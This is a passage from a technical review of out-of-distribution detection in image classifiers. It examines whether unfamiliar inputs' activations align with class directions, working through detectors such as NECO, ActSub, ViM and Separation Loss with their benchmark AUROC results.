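where P h is the projection of the activation onto these directions. The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the space they span. If this space contains all the class directions, no cosine between the activation and a class direction can exceed the ratio. A ratio near zero for every unfamiliar input would therefore prove that none of them is aligned.

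We can conclude much less from a high ratio. With three classes, an activation halfway between two class directions has a ratio of 1 but a cosine of only 0.5 with either of them. In practice, the space used to compute the ratio is also much larger than the class subspace. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Ben Ammar and colleagues used 130 directions to detect CIFAR-100 and 250 to detect SVHN, although the ten classes span only nine. They chose each number by minimising the FPR95 on that unfamiliar dataset, which gives the detector information it would not have in use. They report that performance is stable above a certain number of directions, so the advantage this gives may be small.

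With the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUROC of 86.6% on CIFAR-100 and 95.9% on SVHN, compared with 85.1% and 92.1% for the maximum softmax probability. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the detector did better than the softmax score on SVHN (88.6% against 77.3%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (70.3% against 75.4%). With the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the detector reached 99.0% on CIFAR-100 and 99.9% on SVHN. The softmax score averaged 99.0% over the same two sets, so most of this performance comes from the network and its pretraining.

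For transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the largest logit, which adds information about length and the predicted class. Only the ratio by itself tests the geometric claim. They report the ratio by itself for four networks trained on ImageNet, and the table gives its average AUROC in percent over five unfamiliar datasets.

| Network | Ratio alone | Largest logit alone | Product |
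|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| SwinV2 | 78.3 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 60.1 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 78.9 |

So familiar activations tend to lie closer to the main directions of the training data than unfamiliar ones do, since otherwise the ratio alone would score about 50%. The difference is large in ViT-B/16 but small in DeiT, a transformer trained partly to imitate another network. For the ResNet-50, the ratio reaches only 60.4% on SUN, a set of scene photographs.

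The orthogonal mean doesn't describe single inputs, and these results do so only partly. They show that single unfamiliar inputs share less of the structure of the training data, but AUROC doesn't measure how high their ratios are. The theory also fits the ImageNet transformers poorly, because an even arrangement of 1,000 class means requires 999 dimensions and the activation of ViT-B/16 has only 768. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite this limit to explain why multiplying by the logit helps.

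Liu and Qin later tested NECO, with the logit factor, on the networks and data sets from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 90.0%, almost the same as the softmax score's 89.8%. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, it scored 85.5%, below the softmax score's 87.2%. A right angle would help a detector most on near-OOD images like these, which share many features with the training classes, but the evidence for one is weakest there.

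### Closeness to the predicted class

Liu and Qin measure the angle to a class direction more directly. For an input with predicted class c, they compute

s(h) = cos(w_c, h − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖ = w_c · (h − μ_G) / ‖h − μ_G‖

and then add the length of the activation:

score = s(h) + α ‖h‖₁

Here ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and α sets the weight of the length term. They chose α using images of random noise, which gave 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for ImageNet. Their detector therefore needs no examples from the unfamiliar test sets, unlike NECO. Classes with longer weight vectors tend to cover a larger region of activation space, and the factor ‖w_c‖ makes the detector accept a wider range of angles for them.

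The detector measures each activation's cosine with the direction of its own predicted class, so the alignments of different inputs can't cancel as they do in a mean. If unfamiliar activations were spread evenly over the class directions and matched them as closely as familiar ones do, each would have a high cosine, and the detector would fail.

Liu and Qin tracked the average cosine while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. From early in training, it was consistently higher for CIFAR-10 images than for SVHN images, so the difference in alignment doesn't require complete collapse. By epoch 50 of 100, their detector already reached an AUROC of 94.4% on SVHN, compared with 91.3% for the softmax score.

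They then tested networks that other researchers had trained in the ordinary way. On the six unfamiliar sets for CIFAR-10, the angle term alone averaged 90.47%, with 87.9% on CIFAR-100 and 90.8% on SVHN. Adding the length term changed the average to 90.46%. Both averages are slightly above the softmax score's 89.83% but below the nearest-neighbour distance's 92.18%.

On ImageNet, both terms matter. The table gives the AUROC in percent for a ResNet-50. SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets, and the other three are far-OOD.

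| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.1 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 | 84.9 | 81.6 |
| Cosine alone | 65.8 | 79.9 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 89.0 | 83.3 |
| Cosine times weight length | 66.8 | 80.2 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| Activation length alone | 68.8 | 68.3 | 90.9 | 88.2 | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| Full score | 73.9 | 83.5 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 93.0 | 88.8 |

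The mean for the full score is calculated from the five entries; the paper prints 88.56%. Scaling the cosine by the length of the weight vector raises its mean by about one point, and including the activation length adds about four more. The combination beats each of its parts on every set, so angle and length carry partly different information about unfamiliar inputs. Length also helps other scores based on similarity to the training data. Adding it to the nearest-neighbour distance raised that score's average on the same sets from 82.4% to 86.4%. In SwinV2, a transformer, the length term raised the detector's average from 78.9% to 81.0%.

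Liu and Qin's main claim is that their detector does well on both benchmarks, though it is not the best on either. It averaged 89.5% over the two, compared with 88.2% for the next-best method. The Scale method, which rescales activations before computing the energy score, averaged 90.3% on ImageNet but only 86.0% on CIFAR-10.

### Does collapse explain the length?

Liu and Qin also attribute the greater length of familiar activations to neural collapse. They argue that an evenly spread arrangement needs space, which pushes familiar activations away from the origin, while nothing pushes unfamiliar ones outward. But an even arrangement only requires the class means to have equal lengths and fixed angles between them, so it would be just as even if every activation were a thousandth as long. Cross-entropy explains the length more directly, because lengthening the activation of a correctly classified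 training image always lowers the loss.

The results don't support collapse as the explanation either. If collapse caused the difference in length, length should help most where the classes have collapsed furthest. But adding length to the angle didn't improve detection on CIFAR-10, where the clusters are tight, and improved it by four points on ImageNet, where they are looser. Liu and Qin themselves justify the length term as a way to compensate for weak clustering. Pearce and colleagues found that length carries some information on CIFAR-10, but the angle apparently already provides most of it.

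### How much less aligned

The cosine-only row of the ImageNet table is the most relevant to Zöngür and colleagues' claim that unfamiliar inputs inherit the alignment, because the cosine doesn't depend on any lengths. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs were equally aligned, the value would be about 50% on every set. The lowest value is 65.8%, so familiar inputs are typically better aligned on all five sets, though the margin varies widely.

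We can express these margins in standard deviations if we assume that the cosines of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 91.4%, as on Textures, then means that the average cosine of unfamiliar inputs is 1.9 standard deviations below that of familiar ones. On SSB-hard, the gap is only 0.6 standard deviations, so the two groups largely overlap.

Neither figure gives the cosines. The cosine with the predicted class is also biased upwards, because the network predicts the class with the largest logit, and that class's direction is usually at a small angle to the activation. Even an activation in a random direction would tend to have a positive cosine with its predicted class. The detector's success therefore rules out unfamiliar activations being as strongly aligned as familiar ones in these networks, but they could still be nearly orthogonal to the class directions or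 keep most of that alignment.

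## An ImageNet classifier with its activations split in two

Liu and Qin measured angles to class directions and found unfamiliar images less aligned than familiar ones. Zöngür and colleagues (ICCV 2025) claim that activations from unfamiliar images are biased towards the known class directions, and use this to explain why their detector works, but they don't measure the angles. They cite Ji and Telgarsky's 2020 theorem in support, though it concerns a network's weights, not its activations. They test the claim indirectly, by removing the directions that matter most for classification and checking whether detection improves.

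### Directions that don't affect the prediction

The main network is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 2,048 entries in each activation and 1,000 weight vectors. The weight vectors span at most 1,000 dimensions, so at least 1,048 dimensions are perpendicular to all of them. These dimensions form the null space, and changing the activation within it alters no logit.

One further direction changes the logits but not the probabilities, because it raises every logit by the same amount. The shortest change to the activation that raises every logit by 1 is

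u = W⁺ (1, 1, …, 1)

where the rows of the matrix W are the weight vectors and W⁺ is its pseudoinverse. Zöngür and colleagues call this the softmax-invariant direction. The loss has no slope along it either. Every weight vector has a dot product of 1 with u, so the downhill direction w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k has a dot product of 1 − Σ_k p_k = 0.

To see this in the three-class example, add a small third coordinate to each weight vector:

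w1 = (1, 0, 0.1), w2 = (−0.5, 0.866, 0.1), w3 = (−0.5, −0.866, 0.1)

Moving an activation by 10 along the third axis raises all three logits by 1. The class probabilities stay the same, while the energy score rises by 1.

Other directions have a small effect on the prediction rather than none. To rank them, Zöngür and colleagues use the singular value decomposition

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each singular value on the diagonal of Σ is the distance the logits move when the activation moves one unit along the matching direction. In the example, the singular values are 1.22, 1.22 and 0.17. The two large ones correspond to directions in the plane of the original class directions, and the small one corresponds to the third axis.

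They found that in many networks, the direction with the smallest nonzero singular value is almost the same as the softmax-invariant direction. They suggest that training leaves the weights with little component in this direction because it doesn't affect the loss. Weight decay offers a more specific explanation. The singular value of a direction that shifts all logits equally is √C times the length of the average weight vector (√3 × 0.1 = 0.17 in the example). As Kunin and colleagues showed, the loss alone leaves this average unchanged, but weight decay shrinks it towards zero.

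### Where to cut

Zöngür and colleagues keep the k directions with the largest singular values and call the part of the activation along them the decisive component. The rest is the insignificant component, which contains the null space and the directions with the weakest effect on the logits. They choose k so that the two components have the same average length over the training images. (The printed formula lacks the absolute value that this rule needs.)

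This cut leaves a large insignificant component. When the two parts of an activation are equally long, each contributes half of the squared length, so the cosine between the activation and any vector in the decisive subspace is at most 0.71. Yet classification accuracy has already levelled off at this cut, so the decisive part is nearly enough to tell the classes apart.

The split also depends on neural collapse being incomplete. If it were complete, all C − 1 directions of the class subspace would have equal singular values, so the decomposition couldn't rank them by influence.

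### One score for each part

The insignificant score compares an input with training images. From a random tenth of the training set, it picks the images whose insignificant components have the highest cosines with the input's, averages those cosines to a value s, and computes

−log(1 − s)

The logarithm preserves the order of the inputs but spreads out values close to 1, so averages of 0.90 and 0.99 become 2.3 and 4.6. It also brings the scores into a range similar to the decisive score's.

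The decisive score combines the energy score with activation shaping, which alters the activation before the logits are computed. ReAct, one such method, caps unusually large entries. Another, ASH, keeps only the largest entries and scales them up. The scaling turned out to matter more than the pruning, so a later method, SCALE, skips the pruning and multiplies the whole activation by exp(r), where r is the sum of all entries divided by the sum of the largest ones.

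Zöngür and colleagues argue that the insignificant component interferes with this step. Suppose the first two entries of every weight vector are equal, so that (1, −1, 0, 0) lies in the null space. The activations (3, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 1, 1) then have the same logits. If only the largest entry counts as large, r is 6/3 = 2 for the first and 6/4 = 1.5 for the second, so SCALE multiplies their logits by e² ≈ 7.4 and e^1.5 ≈ 4.5. Removing the null-space part turns both activations into (2, 2, 1, 1), so SCALE multiplies their logits by the same factor.

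The full detector, ActSub, raises the insignificant score to a power λ and multiplies the result by the other score. A validation set determines λ, which is 2 for the ResNet-50.

### Similarity to training images, part by part

The central test computes the cosine score on the decisive component, on the whole activation and on the insignificant component. It uses the same five unfamiliar datasets as Liu and Qin's ImageNet test. The table gives the average AUROC in percent, first for the cosine score alone and then for the cosine score combined with the decisive energy score.

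| Part used for the cosine | Near, alone | Far, alone | Near, combined | Far, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive component | 70.2 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 92.5 |
| Whole activation | 71.8 | 87.8 | 84.1 | 96.0 |
| Insignificant component | 67.5 | 92.7 | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The far-OOD results for the cosine alone support the claim. If far-OOD activations point along the same decisive directions as familiar ones, they will resemble some training activation in those directions, so the cosine should separate the two groups poorly there and do better when those directions are discarded. The cosine scores 76.3% on the decisive component, and discarding that component raises its score from 87.8% to 92.7%.

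For near-OOD inputs the order reverses, and discarding the decisive component lowers the AUROC from 71.8% to 67.5%. The decisive directions therefore aren't the main reason these inputs are hard to detect. The near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, show new kinds of objects in photographs much like ImageNet's. Zöngür and colleagues expect the insignificant directions to encode general statistics of the input, which may hardly differ between these photographs and ImageNet's. Near-OOD inputs may well share the alignment, but the test provides no evidence that removing it would make them easier to detect.

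Inheritance is incomplete even in the far-OOD results. If it were complete, the decisive component would be near 50% rather than 76.3%. A low value could also have another cause: ImageNet's training images may cover the decisive subspace so densely that almost any direction has a close neighbour, whether or not it lies near a class direction. Zöngür and colleagues compare several ways of splitting the activation, but not a random split with parts of the same size, which would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of directions.

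### The same direction, but a smaller share

The test also leaves out one way in which an activation can be poorly aligned. Let h_W be the part of the activation h that lies in the span of the weight vectors. For any weight vector w_c,

cos(w_c, h) = (‖h_W‖ / ‖h‖) · cos(w_c, h_W)

The alignment is therefore the share of the activation's length inside the span, multiplied by the alignment within the span. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar activation both have a cosine of 0.8 with their class direction inside the span, but the familiar one has a share of 0.7 and the unfamiliar one a share of 0.5. Their full cosines are 0.56 and 0.40. A score that uses only the direction inside the span can't distinguish them. Comparing cosines within the decisive component also leaves out most of this difference.

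Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, built a detector on this share, ‖h_W‖/‖h‖, which they call NuSA. They included the share in the training loss of a small, fully connected network that classified activations from a WideResNet. Their main comparison treated five CIFAR-10 classes as known and five as unknown, and averaged the results over all 252 such splits. NuSA beat several general-purpose outlier detectors, but not the nearest-neighbour distance. The WideResNet had trained on all ten classes, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. The method's description is also inconsistent, because the printed loss would lower the share for training inputs, while the detector treats a low share as a sign of an outlier.

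A later test avoids both problems by measuring the share in an ordinarily trained ImageNet network. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) computed it for BiT, a 101-layer variant of ResNet, and reached an AUROC of 95.5% on Textures. This means that in about 19 out of 20 pairs of a texture image and a familiar photograph, the texture image has the smaller share of its activation in the span. As with NECO's ratio, an activation's cosine with any weight vector can't exceed this share, so the cosine's upper limit is usually lower for texture images than for familiar ones. The share was less useful on iNaturalist, whose images show particular species of plants and animals.

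Liu and Qin's results for the ResNet-50 fit this account. Their score, the cosine with the predicted class direction, depends on both factors and averages 90.3% on the same three far-OOD sets, compared with 76.3% for the decisive component here. The two scores also differ in that Liu and Qin subtract the global mean and use weight vectors instead of training images. Still, far-OOD activations can resemble familiar ones within the decisive subspace and be less aligned overall. The claim by Zöngür and colleagues is more plausible for the direction inside that subspace than for alignment as a whole.

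### What activation shaping contributes

With SCALE as its shaping method, ActSub reaches an AUROC of 84.2% on near-OOD inputs and 97.0% on far-OOD inputs, compared with 81.4% and 96.5% for SCALE alone. The FPR95 falls from 59.8% to 52.6% on near-OOD inputs and from 16.5% to 14.3% on far-OOD inputs. The improvement is larger on near-OOD inputs, but the cosine score doesn't cause it, because the decisive score alone reaches an AUROC of 84.9% there.

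To find where that improvement comes from, we can compare SCALE on different parts of the activation. The table gives AUROC in percent for the energy score after shaping.

| Part of the activation given to SCALE | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 81.4 | 96.5 |
| Null space removed | 81.7 | 96.4 |
| Decisive component only | 84.9 | 93.6 |

Removing the exact null space, where activations can differ without changing any logit, gains only 0.3 points on near-OOD inputs. The other 3.2 points come with removing directions that affect the logits weakly. Interference between activations with identical logits therefore explains little of the gain.

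The tuning may explain some of it. Zöngür and colleagues chose the settings of the decisive score while treating ImageNet-R, a collection of ImageNet's classes in other visual styles, as in-distribution, so that the score would depend on the kind of object rather than the style of the picture. They also found that SCALE works best on the decisive component with fewer entries counted as large than on the whole activation. Their results therefore differ from published SCALE results in the tuning as well as in the set of directions used.

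The gain varies with the shaping method. Combining ActSub with ASH raises near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 84.1%. Combining it with ReAct raises near-OOD AUROC only from 77.4% to 77.7%, but raises far-OOD AUROC from 93.7% to 96.6%. On a DenseNet, ActSub beats SCALE by 0.7 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for CIFAR-100, averaged over four OOD datasets.

The decisive component contains far more information about far-OOD inputs than the cosine test measures. It reaches 76.3% in that test but 93.6% with the energy score on the same data, because the energy score also uses the sizes of the logits, which the cosine discards. So even where directions in the decisive subspace are similar, a detector can find unfamiliar inputs by how strongly they activate those directions.

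### The contrary result on MobileNetV2

The table gives AUROC in percent for four unfamiliar sets, including the scene photographs of SUN and Places. On MobileNetV2, a smaller image network designed for phones, the insignificant score averages 76.2%, less than the 78.4% of the maximum softmax probability.

| Unfamiliar set | ResNet-50, insignificant | MobileNetV2, insignificant | MobileNetV2, softmax |
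|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 91.8 | 70.4 | 85.7 |
| SUN | 87.4 | 73.1 | 76.0 |
| Places | 82.1 | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Textures | 98.3 | 96.4 | 76.5 |
| Mean | 89.9 | 76.2 | 78.4 |

With MobileNetV2, the score remains excellent on Textures but falls below the softmax baseline on the other three sets. If class alignment were the main reason unfamiliar inputs go undetected, removing the decisive directions should have helped on those sets too. One possible reason it didn't is that MobileNetV2's activations have only 1,280 entries. This guarantees only 280 null-space dimensions, compared with 1,048 in the ResNet-50, so the insignificant component has to include more directions used for classification. The experiments don't isolate this cause, since the two networks also differ in architecture and training.

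For the ResNet-50, adding the insignificant score to the decisive one raises the AUROC on Textures from 89.1% to 97.7% and lowers it on iNaturalist, SUN and Places by 0.1 to 0.7 points. For MobileNetV2, the AUROC on Textures rises from 92.6% to 95.0% and falls slightly on the other three sets. The gain from combining the scores thus comes entirely from Textures, which contains close-up pictures of surfaces such as fabric or bark, with little object structure.

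The vision transformer ViT-B/16 tests ActSub further, because its activations have only 768 entries for 1,000 classes and no null space is guaranteed. SCALE alone does poorly on this network, with 59.0% on near-OOD inputs and 75.2% on far-OOD inputs. ActSub raises these to 77.1% and 90.6%, but much of the gain comes from correcting for how badly SCALE suits the network. When Zöngür and colleagues replaced SCALE with GEN, a score based on the class probabilities, ActSub improved on GEN alone by only 2.2 points on near-OOD inputs and 0.3 on far-OOD inputs. RMDS, a version of the Mahalanobis score, did better than either form of ActSub on both groups.

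### Do the ignored directions behave like a random network?

Zöngür and colleagues also explain why the insignificant component should be informative. They argue that the network keeps its behaviour from random initialisation in the null space because the loss gives no gradient there. Random networks can produce features that support difficult classification tasks, so this component might retain differences that training has erased elsewhere.

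The absence of a direct gradient is correct, but it doesn't keep the behaviour fixed. Suppose that a linear layer with weights B produces the activation from the output a(x) of the layers below:

h = B a(x)

Let q be a direction in the null space. If q stays there throughout training, the loss never changes qᵀB, so those weights do keep their random initial values. But the activation along q is

q · h = (qᵀB) a(x)

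and training has changed a(x), because the lower layers also serve the decisive directions. Even in this favourable case, the null space holds a random combination of trained features rather than the output of a random network. With more layers in between, the shared-weights formula from the section on deep linear networks allows steps on training images to move the activation along q more freely still.

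Weight decay then shrinks the random part. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies qᵀB by 0.99999, so about 5% of it remains after 300,000 steps. Weight decay alone would therefore make the insignificant component small in a long-trained network. In the ResNet-50, this component is as long as the decisive one, so something else must also act on qᵀB.

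The ReLU function can produce such a component from trained signals alone. Take two classes with weight vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so that (1, 1) is a null-space direction. The values (3, −3) lie exactly along the first class direction, but ReLU turns them into (3, 0), which equals

(1.5, −1.5) + (1.5, 1.5)

Half of the squared length now lies in the null space, and the size of that part depends entirely on the class signal, not on random initial weights. A ResNet-50's activation is an average of ReLU outputs, so at least some of its insignificant component probably arises this way.

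A direct test would compare the null-space activations of a trained network with those of the same network before training, or run the detector on an untrained network. Zöngür and colleagues report neither. *Quantifying Overfitting* (2023) uses properties of the null space to measure how much a network has overfitted its training data. This measure makes sense only if training changes those properties, but it doesn't test the explanation based on random networks.

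*DAVIS* traces the missing information to an earlier step in the network. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 form the activation by averaging each feature over all positions in the image, which discards how the feature varies across the image. The method adds back each feature's maximum and variance before scoring. If most of the information is lost in this averaging, splitting the averaged activation cannot recover it, and alignment with class directions is only part of the problem.

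### Low variance is not low influence

Several detectors split the activation by how much it varies across the training images, instead of by its effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variation, after shifting the origin so that the biases disappear from the logits. For BiT they keep 1,000 directions and call the rest of the activation the residual, r. Their score, written so that higher means more familiar, is

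log Σ_c exp(z_c) − α ‖r‖

The first term is the energy score. The constant α is the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. If these averages are 10 and 5, then α is 2. An input with an energy score of 12 and a residual of length 4 scores 12 − 2 × 4 = 4, while one with the same logits and a residual of length 8 scores 12 − 2 × 8 = −4. ViM stands for virtual-logit matching, since α‖r‖ acts as the logit of an additional class for unfamiliar inputs.

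The table gives the AUROC in percent for BiT. ImageNet-O is a set of images selected because they fool detectors.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.8 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 63.6 | 78.5 |
| Residual length | 80.6 | 97.7 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| ViM | 91.5 | 98.9 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 90.9 |

The residual is strongest on Textures, as the insignificant score is, and weakest on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues report average residual lengths of 8.16 for Textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist, and suggest that the short residuals limit ViM's gains on iNaturalist.

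Despite this similarity, the two splits can treat individual directions differently. Suppose the training activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, but all the weight vectors have the same component along it, so this variation doesn't affect the class probabilities. Along a second direction, the standard deviation is 0.1, but the weights of two classes differ by 50, so a change of one standard deviation moves the gap between their logits by 5. ViM would tend to put this second direction in the residual part, while the singular value decomposition would put it in the decisive part.

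Zöngür and colleagues found that the softmax-invariant direction of the ResNet-50 aligns particularly closely with the direction in which the training activations vary most. A split by variance therefore places much of the softmax-invariant direction among the principal directions, although changes along it don't affect the prediction.

They then measured how this affects detection, using the cosine score on the discarded part under each split. With 512 principal directions removed, the far-OOD AUROC was 71.6%. Forcing the softmax-invariant direction into the discarded part raised it to 90.6%. The exact null space gave 92.2%, and the singular value decomposition 92.7%. This one direction therefore accounts for most of the difference between the methods, possibly because activations have large components of the same sign along it. The cosine would then partly measure the size of the rest of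 the discarded part relative to that component.

But influence is not the better criterion for every score. ViM uses the length of the residual, not its direction, and Wang and colleagues found that residual length detected unfamiliar images better than the NuSA ratio on both Textures and iNaturalist. On the ResNet-50, ViM and the insignificant score alone both have a far-OOD AUROC of 92.7%. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses another criterion, linear discriminant analysis, to separate a part of the activation that discriminates between classes from a residual part. A residual therefore doesn't have to consist of the directions that cross-entropy ignores to be useful.

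### Related tests from 2026

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, describe unfamiliar inputs in almost the opposite way to Zöngür, Hesse and Roth. In their account, far-OOD inputs largely fail to activate the characteristic directions of their predicted class, while near-OOD inputs activate them much as familiar inputs do. They get these directions by training a sparse autoencoder, rather than using the final layer's weight vectors. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. For each class, they select the 16 directions that the class's training images activate most.

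The signal measures how far an input lies from the mean of its predicted class within these 16 dimensions, relative to how much that class varies along each of them. Adding the signal to each of 18 existing detectors improved its near-OOD AUROC on seven ImageNet networks. For a ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC of a version of the Mahalanobis score from 74.7% to 78.2%. Using 16 random dimensions instead gave 74.5%, so the improvement depends on which dimensions are used.

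Near-OOD inputs thus resemble their predicted class closely but not perfectly, and the remaining difference lies in directions specific to that class. This fits the central test of Zöngür and colleagues, where the decisive component detected near-OOD inputs better than the insignificant one. Discarding class-related directions therefore removes useful information about the inputs that are hardest to detect.

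The two accounts of far-OOD inputs differ less than they seem to. A weak response to class directions lowers the share of the activation that lies along them, and a cosine computed inside the decisive subspace doesn't measure that share. The Textures results don't fit neatly into Shin and Kim's account either. On two transformers, their signal alone reached only about 74% to 78% on Textures, against about 89% on iNaturalist, because the texture images deviated little within the subspace of their predicted class. This gives some support, for these images, to the idea that unfamiliar inputs are hard to tell from familiar ones along class-related directions.

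They also reproduced the weakness of activation shaping outside convolutional networks. ASH reached 95.7% on far-OOD inputs with the ResNet-50, but 51.6% with ViT-B/16 and 44.6% with Swin-T, both transformers. They didn't include ActSub among the 18 detectors they tested, so their experiments provide no independent confirmation of its results.

Most of the detailed evidence for ActSub's split comes from a single trained ResNet-50. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) evaluates 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained with a different strategy. Applying the decisive and insignificant scores to a collection like this would show how much the results depend on training when the architecture is fixed. The comparison between ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 can't separate the effects of training and architecture.

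## Networks trained with a changed loss

Nearly all the networks measured so far were trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Measuring them can show that activations for unfamiliar inputs lean towards class directions and that detectors miss some of these inputs, but it can't show that the alignment causes the misses. Changing the loss is a better test of this. If alignment makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, detection should improve when training steers their activations away from the class directions or weakens the pull towards those directions.

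### Steering unfamiliar images out of the class subspace

The most direct intervention needs examples of unfamiliar images. Outlier Exposure, an established method, continues training with auxiliary images from outside the known classes, and adds a loss that is lowest when the network gives all classes the same probability:

L_OE = −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a term for the angles. Their Separation Loss is the average absolute cosine between an auxiliary image's activation and the weight vectors:

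L_Sep = (1/C) Σ_k |cos(w_k, h)|

A third term, the clustering loss −cos(w_y, h), pulls the activation of each familiar image towards the weight vector of its class. The network minimises cross-entropy plus the clustering loss on familiar images, and 0.5 L_OE + L_Sep on auxiliary images.

In the three-class example, the two losses on auxiliary images push the activation (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) in different directions. The downhill direction of Outlier Exposure is (−0.092, −0.133, 0), which shrinks the part in the class subspace and leaves the third coordinate unchanged. The downhill direction of the Separation Loss is (−0.309, −0.551, 0.284), which also pushes the activation into the null space, along which cross-entropy does not change. The activation (0.01, 0, 0) has almost equal class probabilities, so its Outlier Exposure loss is close to the minimum. But it points exactly along w1, so its Separation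 Loss is 0.67, the highest possible value in this example.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet with 300,000 auxiliary images from the Tiny Images collection and tested it on five other unfamiliar sets, including SVHN, Textures and Places365. The table gives the averages in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax score | 53.42 | 89.96 | 79.07 | 72.69 |
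| With Outlier Exposure | 3.36 | 99.02 | 37.77 | 92.21 |
| With Outlier Exposure and clustering | 3.62 | 98.96 | 39.91 | 91.22 |
| With Outlier Exposure and separation | 2.65 | 99.00 | 33.30 | 93.42 |
| With all three | 2.49 | 98.93 | 29.47 | 94.00 |

Outlier Exposure accounts for 98% of the drop in FPR95 from plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and 83% on CIFAR-100. Adding the Separation Loss gives a clear further gain on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 little room for improvement remains and AUROC falls slightly.

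Wu and colleagues also measured the average cosine between an activation and the weight vector of its predicted class. With plain cross-entropy, this average was 0.69 for familiar images and 0.47 for unfamiliar test images. For a random direction in the 128 dimensions of their main CIFAR network, the highest cosine with any class's weight vector would average about 0.14 with ten classes and 0.22 with 100. Unfamiliar images were therefore about two thirds as aligned as familiar ones, which supports a partial version of the claim by Zöngür and colleagues. Fine-tuning with all three losses raised the familiar average to 0.75 and lowered the unfamiliar one to very nearly zero.

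A second measure suggests that the activations did move, and that the average of zero isn't just the result of positive and negative values cancelling. The error in reconstructing activations from the weight vectors rose from 0.32 to 0.86 for unfamiliar images and from 0.19 to 0.43 for familiar ones.

The direction in which the loss pushes auxiliary activations affects detection. When Wu and colleagues instead maximised the Euclidean distance between these activations and the weight vectors, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 43.2%, worse than with Outlier Exposure alone. The new losses also help less when the network has no spare dimensions. In a narrower WideResNet with 64 activation entries for 100 classes, the weight vectors can span all 64 dimensions, and adding the losses lowered FPR95 by only 2.2 points, compared with 8.3 in the wider network. On ImageNet, the gain was 2.9 points for a ResNet-50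 but only 0.6 points for ViT-B/16, which has fewer activation entries than classes. The networks in each comparison differ in more than the number of dimensions, but both results fit the idea that the loss works by moving unfamiliar activations into unused directions.

On CIFAR-10, FPR95 stayed between 2.3% and 2.5% as the weight of the Separation Loss rose from 0.1 to 2, with the clustering weight fixed at 1. A small weight may be enough, or the amount of separation may matter little once Outlier Exposure has provided most of the improvement.

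For detectors that have no auxiliary images, the result is mainly evidence that a classifier doesn't need to align unfamiliar inputs with the class directions. The ResNet-50 classified ImageNet slightly better after the steering than with Outlier Exposure alone (76.10% against 76.04%). But plain cross-entropy doesn't move unfamiliar activations into the free dimensions, so these detectors have to rely on the differences the network happens to leave, such as the gap between 0.69 and 0.47, and choosing a better score can't give them the larger gap.

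### Taking length out of the loss

Other changes need only familiar images. Two kinds of normalisation remove the reward that cross-entropy gives for longer activations. LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 against overconfidence, divides the logits by the length of the logit vector during training:

L = −log [exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ_k exp(z_k / (τ‖z‖))]

The constant τ sets how confident the network can become. With three evenly spread classes, a perfectly aligned activation gives its class a probability of 63% if τ is 1 and 99.999% if τ is 0.1. If the biases are zero, doubling an activation no longer changes the loss, so only changes of direction can lower it.

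LogitNorm thus reduces the training pressure on length but still trains the angle. Feng, Jin and Wang (2024), in *CASE*, compared it with cross-entropy using the same detection score, ODIN, which softens the softmax with a high temperature and slightly alters the input. Averaged over nine out-of-distribution datasets, the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10 was 88.2% with LogitNorm and 88.4% with cross-entropy. For CIFAR-100, it was 74.6% with LogitNorm and 78.1% with cross-entropy. Reducing the pressure on length didn't improve detection in this test, but ODIN may not be the best score for a network trained with LogitNorm, since both methods adjust the scale of the logits.

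L2 normalisation acts one step earlier, by scaling the activation itself to length one:

z_k = w_k · h/‖h‖ + b_k

L2 normalisation seems almost the same as LogitNorm, but it affects the null space differently. LogitNorm's loss depends only on the logits, so the third coordinate in the example has no effect on it. With L2 normalisation, the vector's length is fixed, so a large third coordinate makes all the logits smaller. The downhill direction for (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) becomes (0.98, −0.23, −0.16), so training now shrinks the third coordinate directly instead of slowly making it small relative to the rest of the vector.

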